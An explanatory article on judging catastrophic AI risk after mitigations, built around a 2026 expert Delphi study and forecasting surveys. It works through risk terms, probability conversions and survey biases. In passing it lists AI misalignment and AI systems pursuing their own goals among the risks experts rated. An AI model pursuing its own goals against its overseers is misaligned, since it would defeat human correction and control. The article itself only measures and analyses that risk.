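# Judging the catastrophic risk that remains after AI mitigations

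## The terms and units needed to judge a remaining risk

Residual risk is the danger that remains after people have taken measures against it. Nuclear and aviation regulators have worked with stated limits on risk since at least the 1980s. The makers and overseers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must now make the same kind of judgment with far less information. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who were polled anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers. The experts expected affordable measures to reduce all 24 AI risks on the list, but still gave five of them a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Co-author Neil Thompson said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that in nuclear power or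 aviation, "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable".

Checking that claim takes a few terms that people often mix up, and two pieces of arithmetic.

### Five terms and a wood stove

In safety work, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses a broader definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which also covers unexpected benefits. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints the ISO vocabulary in full.

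Suppose a family heats an old cottage with a wood stove, and the harm in question is a fire that destroys the house. If nobody sweeps the chimney and the stove stands on bare floorboards, the chance of such a fire is 12 in 1,000 each year (all figures in this example are invented). This is the *unmitigated risk*, the probability and severity of harm before counting a given set of protective measures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk standards call it inherent risk.

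Sweeping the chimney every autumn halves the chance of a fire from 12 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. A stone hearth halves it again, to 3 in 1,000. This is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after these measures. According to the ISO entry reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, residual risk can also contain unidentified risk. A hidden crack in the flue, for example, adds to the family's risk even if nobody's estimate includes it. Any calculated residual risk therefore covers only the dangers that somebody thought to look for.

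*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds relative to a chosen baseline. With a clean chimney, the family's stove has a fire risk of 3 in 1,000. If they would otherwise use an electric heater, with a risk of 1 in 1,000, the stove adds 2 in 1,000. If they would otherwise use an open fireplace, with a risk of 5 in 1,000, the stove reduces the risk by 2 in 1,000. Marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline, and AI developers have no common one. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. People disagree about whether such comparisons are a sound way to decide what risk is acceptable.

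*Risk tolerance* is how much risk a person, company or society is willing to bear. Suppose the family would accept a risk of 2 in 1,000 to have a warm house. ISO defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear the *residual* risk in order to reach one's objectives, so the family should compare its tolerance with the 3 in 1,000 that remains, not the original 12. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapts the ISO definition for AI in *Framing Risk* (2023) but declines to prescribe any tolerance, on the grounds that the acceptable level depends on the application and its context.

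A *risk threshold*, which turns a tolerance into a rule, is a stated level of risk above which action is required. For example, the family agrees not to light the stove whenever the estimated chance of a fire is above 2 in 1,000. Sweeping the stove and installing a new hearth removed three-quarters of the danger, but the remaining risk is still above the threshold, so the family does not light the stove.

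Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the pairing of tolerance and threshold to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only quantify risk, and society's decision-makers should decide how much of it to accept. But writers don't always distinguish the two terms. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list "risk tolerances" as another name for thresholds.

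The family's rule is hard to apply because nobody can measure a chance of 2 in 1,000 by inspecting a chimney. They can measure soot, so a rule such as "sweep when the soot is 3 millimetres thick" uses soot depth in place of the risk itself. AI companies do much the same with *capability thresholds*, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled and capability thresholds as easier to evaluate reliably. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on capabilities for actual decisions. However, capability thresholds leave out the surroundings. A model's test score is the same whether few or many people want to misuse it, just as soot depth is the same whether or not someone has stacked hay against the chimney.

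### "Business as usual" already contains safeguards

The Delphi study compared two futures that are easy to mistake for the unmitigated and the residual risk, and some of the publicity described them that way. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) introduced the higher set of figures with the words "If no action is taken to reduce risk", and MIT Sloan wrote of "current trajectories without mitigation".

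The experts were instead asked about two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" and add no further AI-specific mitigations. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Existing practices already include a good deal of risk mitigation. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how the companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Several companies also released models that year with extra safeguards, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

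In the cottage, business as usual means a swept chimney but no hearth, which leaves a risk of 6 in 1,000. That risk is residual with respect to the sweeping and unmitigated with respect to the hearth. Someone who mistakes it for the risk of an untended stove will conclude that precautions can only halve the risk, when together they cut it by three-quarters. Similarly, the gap between the Delphi scenarios measures how much *additional* effort might reduce the risk. The study did not examine how dangerous AI would be if every present safeguard disappeared.

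The present safeguards could also weaken. Many of the measures in company frameworks are voluntary, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights (the files that make up a trained model). The business-as-usual estimates assume that existing practices continue, so if companies dropped those practices, the true figures would presumably be higher.

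### Where the verdict falls

Standards differ in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues reduce the usual process of risk management to five steps:

1. Set criteria. Decide what the assessment covers, how to measure risk and how much of it is acceptable.
2. Identify. Find the sources of risk, the events that could follow, the controls already in place and the possible consequences.
3. Analyse. Estimate how likely and how severe those consequences are.
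4. Evaluate. Compare the estimate with the criteria.
5. Mitigate. If the risk is too high, reduce it.

The steps in the list form a loop. After mitigation, the assessor analyses the risk again, evaluates the new estimate, and repeats the process until the risk is acceptable. A developer who cannot make the risk acceptable should hold back the system, or withdraw it if it is already on the market. The assessor therefore judges residual risk at the evaluation step, on the second or a later pass, and has not judged it if they stop after putting the safeguards in.

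Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a risk threshold in advance guards against motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. For example, a family that has just paid for a stone hearth will be tempted to decide that a remaining risk of 3 in 1,000 is acceptable if it hasn't already set a threshold.

The Delphi study fits this scheme only in part. Its experts did the analysis by estimating the probability of each level of harm. Saeri and colleagues did the evaluation, writing that many risk-governance frameworks would count a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Nobody had agreed on a criterion for AI beforehand, so the strength of that judgment depends on how well criteria from those frameworks apply to AI. Saeri and colleagues also note that they used 10% as a descriptive reference level and that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across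 it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Microsoft's framework aims to reduce residual risk to "an acceptable level" but offers no risk modelling, in any risk domain, to show that its safeguards would do so. Outsiders therefore have no way to repeat the risk evaluation that Microsoft says it intends to do.

### From five years to one

The Delphi experts gave probabilities over five years, while nuclear limits are usually set per year. The easiest way to convert between them is to use the probability that no event occurs.

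Call the chance of a catastrophe in any one year p. The chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − p. If p stays constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance P of at least one catastrophe in the whole period is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for the annual figure gives

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For 10% over five years, the fifth root of 0.9 is about 0.979, so p is about 2.1%. The same sum turns the study's other figures into annual ones:

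| Chance over five years | What the figure refers to | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | "Dangerous capabilities" under business as usual | 4.7% |
| 12% | The same risk with pragmatic mitigations | 2.5% |
| 10% | The study's reference level | 2.1% |

Dividing by five gives 4.3%, 2.4% and 2.0%, which is close enough for rough work. The error grows with the probability. A 60% chance over five years is 16.7% a year, but dividing by five gives 12%.

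The assumption of a constant p is doubtful for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Yearly chances of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% also give a risk of roughly 10% over five years, by the same multiplication of safe years. In this case 2.1% a year is a fair average, but it understates the risk in the fifth year, which is nearly double. Someone comparing the figure with an annual limit would therefore want to know which year they are in.

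### From one reactor to all of them

Safety limits often apply to a single unit of activity, such as one reactor running for a year or one aircraft flying for an hour. The public is exposed to all the units at once, so the total risk the limit allows is the limit multiplied by the number of units.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows each reactor a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident per year, and that 400 reactors are running. If every reactor is exactly at the limit, the fleet will average 400 × 0.00001 = 0.004 accidents a year, or one every 250 years. Now suppose an aviation regulator allows a 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal crash per flight-hour, and airlines fly 40 million hours a year. That limit allows an average of 0.4 crashes a year, or one every two and a half years. The aviation limit looks a thousand times stricter but allows a hundred times as many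 accidents a year.

Those results are frequencies, or average numbers of events per year, so unlike probabilities they can be greater than 1. For N independent units that each have a chance q of an accident, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For the reactors this is 0.4%, almost the same as the frequency. For the aircraft it is about 33%, noticeably lower than the frequency of 0.4, because some years would have two or three crashes and many would have none. If the units share a flaw, the average still holds, but accidents cluster and the formula no longer applies.

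A limit on total risk can also be divided into limits for each developer. If a society will accept one AI catastrophe in 10,000 years, and ten developers have equally dangerous systems, each developer's share is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If ten more such developers enter the market, each share has to halve to keep the total the same. If the limit per developer stayed fixed instead, the total risk could double even though every developer complied.

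### Outcome, period and unit

A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret unless the outcome is defined. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. At the lower threshold, the probability for those risks would have been close to 100%. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger events, on the order of 800 million deaths, produced much lower estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different people made those forecasts, which accounts for some of the gap, but a reader who sees only "10%" and "0.35%" may greatly overestimate how much the two groups disagree.

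Each Delphi figure covers one category of risk for the whole world, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". MIT Sloan therefore warns against combining the 24 figures into a single chance of catastrophe.

The Delphi result differs from an actual nuclear limit in period, unit and outcome. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. The Delphi figure is a 10% chance, over five years and across the world, of a million deaths or a comparable loss. The period is easy to convert, since 10% over five years is 2.1% a year. Converting the unit requires a count of plants and a decision about what the equivalent of a plant is for AI. No formula converts the outcome. The British figure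 concerns what Khlaaf and Myers West call individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies, whereas the Delphi figure is closer to societal risk, the chance that a single event kills a great many people. Converting one to the other requires deciding how much rarer an accident must be when it kills a million people instead of one.

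## Asking experts how likely catastrophe is with and without mitigations

AI has no record of catastrophes comparable to aviation's record of crashes, so anyone who wants a probability has to ask people for one. The answer depends a good deal on who is asked and how the question is worded. Earlier surveys mostly covered AI as a whole. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks separately, each with and without further mitigations.

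### Three rounds and a hundred points

Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a policy institute or a government agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 272 people who qualified came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Of those who named an employer, about two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations. Nine worked at frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable models) and twelve worked for governments.

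In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings, with reasons if they wished. In October they saw charts of the whole panel's answers, read one another's reasons without names attached, and could then change their ratings. They repeated this in November. The method lets people learn from a good argument without deferring to whoever is most famous. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

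The experts chose to rate the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 10 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 10% chance that the harm would reach that level by late 2030.

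They did this twice, once for business as usual, in which existing practices continue and nobody adds AI-specific mitigations, and once for pragmatic mitigations. The only description of the second scenario was that organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

### Halving a risk can move the score by half a point

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and the highest was 21.5%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, the highest at 12%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

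Saeri and colleagues also gave each risk a severity score from 1 to 5, which is the average level weighted by probability. Mitigations lowered this score for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The median fall was 0.44 points, which sounds like much less than a halving. An invented example shows how both descriptions can be true:

| Level | Score | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
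|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| Minor | 2 | 10% | 21% |
| Substantial | 3 | 35% | 39% |
| Severe | 4 | 30% | 21% |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 20% | 11% |
| Average score | | 3.50 | 3.06 |

The score falls by 0.44. But each step up the scale multiplies the harm by a hundred or more, so nearly all the expected loss comes from the top level. A catastrophic loss starts at $100 billion on the study's scale, so a 20% chance of one adds at least $20 billion to the expected loss. A severe loss starts at $100 million, so a 30% chance of one may add as little as $30 million. In this example the minimum expected loss falls by 45%, from about $20 billion to about $11 billion, so someone who saw only the scores would badly underrate the mitigations.

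The percentages are also easy to misread. The 21.5% is the average number of points that the experts put on the top level, Catastrophic. Nobody chose a single level, but MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, labels its bars as the "percentage who chose Catastrophic".

An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. If eight of ten experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 80%, the mean is 20%, even though most of them said 5%. The real panel may have looked somewhat like this, since Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on how probable catastrophic outcomes are.

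### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, democratic norms and privacy. A risk could reach the catastrophic level in any of these areas, so an expert could put points on "catastrophic" without expecting any deaths. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a total surveillance state or several countries losing power.

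Economists compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one death avoided. The forecasting question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, roughly in line with the values that US regulators use. At that value, the threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold for catastrophe of $100 billion. Even at $1 million per death, the two thresholds would differ tenfold.

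The mismatch gets worse towards the top of the scale. Dividing the lowest qualifying loss at each level by the lowest qualifying number of deaths gives the price per death that the scale implies:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $1 million |
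| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | $100,000 |

The lowest two levels on the full scale involve no deaths. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after their pilot test. One panellist asked which level to pick for a loss in that range, and also pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would count as a catastrophe, even if society were flourishing.

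The experts also had to decide whether to add up small losses. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the experts were rating harm over five years, and some clearly counted the total. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years.

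Cybercrime illustrates how easily a running total can pass $100 billion. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and forecasters. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even with slow AI progress. Filling in the missing years with straight lines gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI caused three-fifths of that, AI-caused losses reported to this one US agency would be enough to pass the Delphi threshold.

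Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the anchors may not be equivalent, that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify. They argue that comparing 24 very different risks requires a common scale. They adapted theirs from existing frameworks, and think a better one would need its own Delphi study. This defence is fair for ranking the risks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the chance of a million deaths, because the experts never gave that number separately.

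### Every expert imagined a different package

The experts received no list of mitigations, no budget and no date for adopting them, and their comments show that they made different assumptions. One expert rating dangerous capabilities assumed compulsory testing before release and controls on computing power. Another, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, attributed much of the benefit to slowing down AI progress. A third, writing about power centralisation, assumed that "pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition" and so expected less from them. A fourth objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear operators don't cut costs on safety.

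Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. A detailed package would also have included policy assumptions that experts might reasonably reject. In the pilot test, six people took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, as intended. The researchers accept that differences between the packages experts imagined add noise to the comparison.

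Noise would matter less if we knew what the average package of mitigations contained. But a government that wanted to bring the top risk down from 21.5% to 12% could not learn from the survey what to do or what it would cost. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or how feasible they were, and they list this among the study's limitations. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey that did ask about both. Its 76 experts judged 27 measures against four risks, and could mark a measure as not yet technically feasible. But they rated how far they agreed that each measure would be effective, so their answers don't give the probability of a risk before and after mitigation.

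The statistical tests don't settle the matter either. The fall in severity was significant for all 24 risks, with p below 0.001 after correction for multiple testing. This means the experts consistently gave lower numbers when told to imagine helpful efforts, as would be expected. One panellist noticed that their answer had moved by about five percentage points, and wondered how much of this came from a habit of shifting estimates by round numbers.

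The reduction that experts report is therefore a forecast about human effort as much as about AI. An expert will report a small reduction if they believe either that companies will do little under the heading of "pragmatic" or that companies will do a lot but none of it will work. Experts with these two beliefs would want quite different policies.

### Specialists rating their own fields

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through their database and referrals, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The remaining panellists presumably came through the public self-nomination form and professional networks. People who worry about AI have more reason to answer a survey about its dangers, so the panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Each expert also rated only the fields they knew, and people often choose a field because they think it matters.

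The researchers concede both points and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. They used specialists anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that a generalist lacks. That is a good reason to trust the panel's comparisons between risks more than its absolute numbers.

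As a partial check on the ranking, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second. Both were also near the top for severity, so the top of the list doesn't depend entirely on specialists overrating the risks they study. Overreliance on AI, by contrast, was eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity. The experts' choices also can't be used to check whether an estimate of 20% should have been 2%.

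The study's confidence intervals can't be used to check that either. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but a bias that the whole panel shared would shift the entire interval. The intervals do show that the count of 18 is uncertain. For example, false information scored 12.8%, with an interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so chance alone could have put it below the line.

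### Twenty-four overlapping risks

The categories overlap partly because one risk contributes to another. For example, a race between companies could lead to the release of a dangerous model, and the resulting disaster would count under both "competitive dynamics" and "dangerous capabilities". In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes co-author Peter Slattery, who calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

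Any combined probability depends heavily on how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the risks were all aspects of the same few disasters, the combined chance could be close to 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, but they did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and their data can't narrow the range between those two figures.

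The estimates may also fail to isolate the risk that AI adds. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes instead of just AI. If not, AI might have become associated with every danger because people are putting it into everything. A panellist asked whether "harm" meant an absolute amount or the difference from a world without AI. The survey didn't specify which, so some answers may cover total risk and others only the risk AI adds.

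LEAP's researchers asked about this more directly, requesting estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe both from AI and from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some respondents argued that AI will be so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the non-AI routes substantial risks in their own right. Forecasters therefore disagree about Grilo's objection, and surveying them only about AI can't resolve it.

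### How five boxes could lift small chances

When people divide probability among categories, they tend to start from an even split and adjust too little. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, because the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided. With five categories, an even split is 20% each. The Delphi panel's highest figure for catastrophe was 21.5%, close enough to 20% that this bias may have affected it.

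A simple model shows how much this might matter. Suppose an expert's answer is a mixture of their real belief and the even split, with weight w on the even split:

answer = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief

If w is a quarter, an expert who believes a catastrophe is impossible will still report 5%, and one who believes the chance is 1% will report 5.75%. The finding that all 24 risks stayed above 5% is therefore the most vulnerable to this bias, since a moderate pull towards the even split could produce it even if the experts thought catastrophe almost impossible.

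The larger figures are more robust. With the same weight, a reported 21.5% corresponds to a belief of 22%, and a reported 12% to a belief of about 9%. The bias would then make mitigations look *less* effective than the experts thought, because it pulls both answers towards 20%.

It is unclear whether the panel behaved like this. Some experts didn't spread their points evenly. One put 70% on "substantial" and 30% on "severe" for discrimination, which left nothing for "catastrophic", and another put 40% on "catastrophic" for governance failure. Saeri and colleagues mention framing effects in general, but not this one. They chose five levels because more would have made the survey harder to complete. A direct test would give half of a new panel the same scale with "catastrophic" split into three boxes by death toll. If the total for those three were well above the other half's single figure,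 that would show that the estimates depend partly on the number of boxes.

### What forecasters expect

Saeri and colleagues argue that their results are "broadly consistent" with those from forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This standard is loose, since forecasts of 1% and 10% would meet it. The platform question they cite also uses a different threshold, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

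In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Assuming such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. This implies an overall chance by 2031 of about 16% for experts (a quarter of 62%) and about 18% for superforecasters.

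This is hard to reconcile with the Delphi figures. Any single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also count for LEAP, where 50 deaths are enough, and LEAP's question covers every kind of AI risk. LEAP's probability should therefore be higher than the Delphi probability for any one risk, yet the Delphi panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even with a slightly earlier deadline.

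The Delphi estimates may be higher because the experts counted things that LEAP's question leaves out, such as intangible harms and losses that build up over thousands of incidents. Their comments support this explanation. The Delphi experts may also have been more pessimistic, which is plausible given how they were recruited. The reporting method matters too, because the Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians.

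LEAP also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. For 2050, the estimates are 1% and 5%, a fivefold difference compared with about twelvefold for 2030. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of such a disaster by 2030 at 0.01% and specialists at 0.35%.

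Estimates for such extreme questions depend heavily on who answers. Specialists in that tournament gave a probability 35 times as high as the superforecasters' for the same outcome. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring together 22 people from both camps. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. But for LEAP's event with 50 deaths, superforecasters gave a slightly higher figure than the experts. The two groups mostly disagree about whether harm will grow to an enormous scale. Superforecasters have earned trust on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a track record of forecasting events that kill a tenth of humanity.

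The superforecasters' lower figures for extreme disasters don't necessarily reflect doubt about AI's capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

The LEAP answers allow a crude estimate of the chance of at least a million deaths by about 2030, which neither group of researchers asked about separately. The estimate uses a 16% chance of 50 deaths, and a chance of 800 million deaths of 0.08% with slow progress or 1% with rapid progress. If the probability falls by the same factor each time the death toll grows tenfold, the chance of at least a million deaths is 0.7% with slow progress and 3% with rapid progress. Both are probably too high, because the 16% includes events that cost $100 billion and kill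 nobody.

The forecasters' answers imply a risk several times lower than the Delphi panel's headline figures if "catastrophe" means a million deaths. But if it means $100 billion in accumulated losses, the cybercrime forecasts suggest that some of the Delphi figures are too low. Even a risk of 0.7% over five years is about 1 in 700 a year.

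## Finding which risks stay high after mitigation

The Delphi panel expected pragmatic mitigations to roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from the worst AI risks, but the effect varied widely by risk. The estimated chance fell by well over half for competitive dynamics, the race between companies or countries to build and release AI quickly, but by less than a third for environmental harm. A risk that barely responds to pragmatic mitigations may need a different kind of measure.

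### Eight risks before and after

Saeri and colleagues report most of the figures below. The 17% for environmental harm and the mitigated 7% for false information come from PPC Land's trade-press article *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The second column gives the number of panellists who claimed expertise in each risk.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
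|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 39% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | between 11% and 19% | 11% | at most 42% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 58% |
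| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% | 45% |

Two of the starting figures are inferences. Misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%, so it started at about 17%. Saeri and colleagues give no starting figure for inequality and unemployment in their text, but they list the four largest cuts, the smallest of which is 8 points. The cut for inequality and unemployment was presumably no larger, which puts its starting figure between 11% and 19%. PPC Land's two numbers also deserve some caution, because the article names fraud as the panel's top concern when it was weapons and cyberattacks.

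The intervals are too wide to support most comparisons between the starting figures. Dangerous capabilities started 4.9 points above competitive dynamics, for example. If two separate groups of experts had rated these risks, intervals this wide would mean that a gap of up to about 7 points could easily be chance. (Some experts probably rated both, which changes the sum a little.)

Saeri and colleagues give no numerical intervals for the mitigated figures. If we roughly assume that each interval shrank in proportion to its estimate, the interval around the 11% for power centralisation would run from about 7% to 15%. The panel's answers would then be too imprecise to show that power centralisation stays above 10%, or that it ranks below the three risks at 12%. The gap between dangerous capabilities (about 9% to 15%) and competitive dynamics (about 5% to 9%) would be better supported after mitigation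 than before.

The figure for environmental harm is the least certain because only 34 experts rated it. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters. If the environmental experts disagreed as much as the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities did, the interval around their 12% figure would run from about 7% to 17%.

The fall within a single risk is on firmer ground than any of these comparisons, because the same people answered both questions.

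### Ranking by what remains or by the share removed

Environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tie for the highest risk remaining after mitigation, while competitive dynamics has the lowest. Mitigation also removes the largest share of the risk from competitive dynamics and the smallest share from environmental harm. Rounding can't reverse that order, because the reduction could be anywhere from 55% to 61% for competitive dynamics and from 24% to 34% for environmental harm. The four risks with reductions between 43% and 47% are effectively tied.

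Someone deciding whether a risk is acceptable should look at how much risk remains, since a tolerance applies to that amount. The share removed is a better indicator of whether ordinary measures work. The risk from dangerous capabilities stays high partly because it started so high, and more of the same measures might reduce it further. The risk of environmental harm started lower and hardly changed, which suggests that the experts either saw little that would help or didn't think that "efforts to address risks from AI" would extend to power stations.

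Measured in percentage points, the largest cuts went to risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations and say that their design can't separate them:

- Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce.
- Mitigations may already be under way for them.
- A high figure simply has more room to fall. A risk at 20% can drop by ten points, and a risk at 8% can't.

The table allows a partial check on the last of these. If room to fall were the whole explanation, risks that started at the same figure would end at similar figures. Competitive dynamics, misalignment and environmental harm all started at about 17%, but they ended at 7%, 9% and 12%. The starting figures can't explain that spread, although chance may explain some of it, especially with so few environmental experts.

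The explanation that mitigations are already under way doesn't fit the scenarios well, because business as usual includes existing practices. Work that has already taken effect should lower the business-as-usual figure and leave less for further efforts to remove. The explanation works only if experts were counting plans that companies and governments had begun but not finished. The most natural explanation is therefore that some risks are easier to reduce, although nobody asked the panel about this directly.

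### Why five risks stay above 10%

The research group MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, told the experts to use the highest severity level when a risk could cause several types of harm. The type of harm most likely to reach the catastrophic level therefore differs among the five risks.

Dangerous capabilities remain a high risk after mitigation because, according to a reason Saeri and colleagues quote, new abilities emerge as developers scale up their models, which makes them hard to predict. A company can't design a safeguard against an ability it doesn't know about. The expert who assumed compulsory testing and controls on computing power still expected a good deal of risk to remain as models spread. These capabilities would most directly cause a catastrophe by leading to deaths, for instance if a model helped someone make and release a pathogen.

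Evidence from 2025 is mixed. The companies that added safeguards against biological weapons that year evidently thought the danger might be close. But they anticipated it, which counts against the claim that such abilities arrive without warning. One panellist argued that serious harm had already happened, estimating that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war in Ukraine. Even the upper estimate is a tenth of the million deaths that the scale requires.

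An expert on weapons and cyberattacks expected attacks by states and criminals to be a "permanent fixture". Such attacks would most likely reach the catastrophic level through financial damage, although one that left several countries without power would also qualify. Slattery told Burnham that AI is improving fastest in areas that include coding and hacking, and that most modern infrastructure depends on software, which gives attackers many targets. A panellist who tests the security of AI projects reported that criminals now sell AI-enabled attack tools as a service, so buyers need less skill.

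Another panellist thought AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost more than $20 billion a year but wasn't especially gloomy. This expert argued that defenders who have the same tools as attackers can detect attacks and rebuild, much as people in earthquake zones learn to do. If so, part of the remaining 12% is a large recurring cost that society can recover from. Treating that part like the chance of an engineered pandemic would be a mistake, even though both count as catastrophic on the scale.

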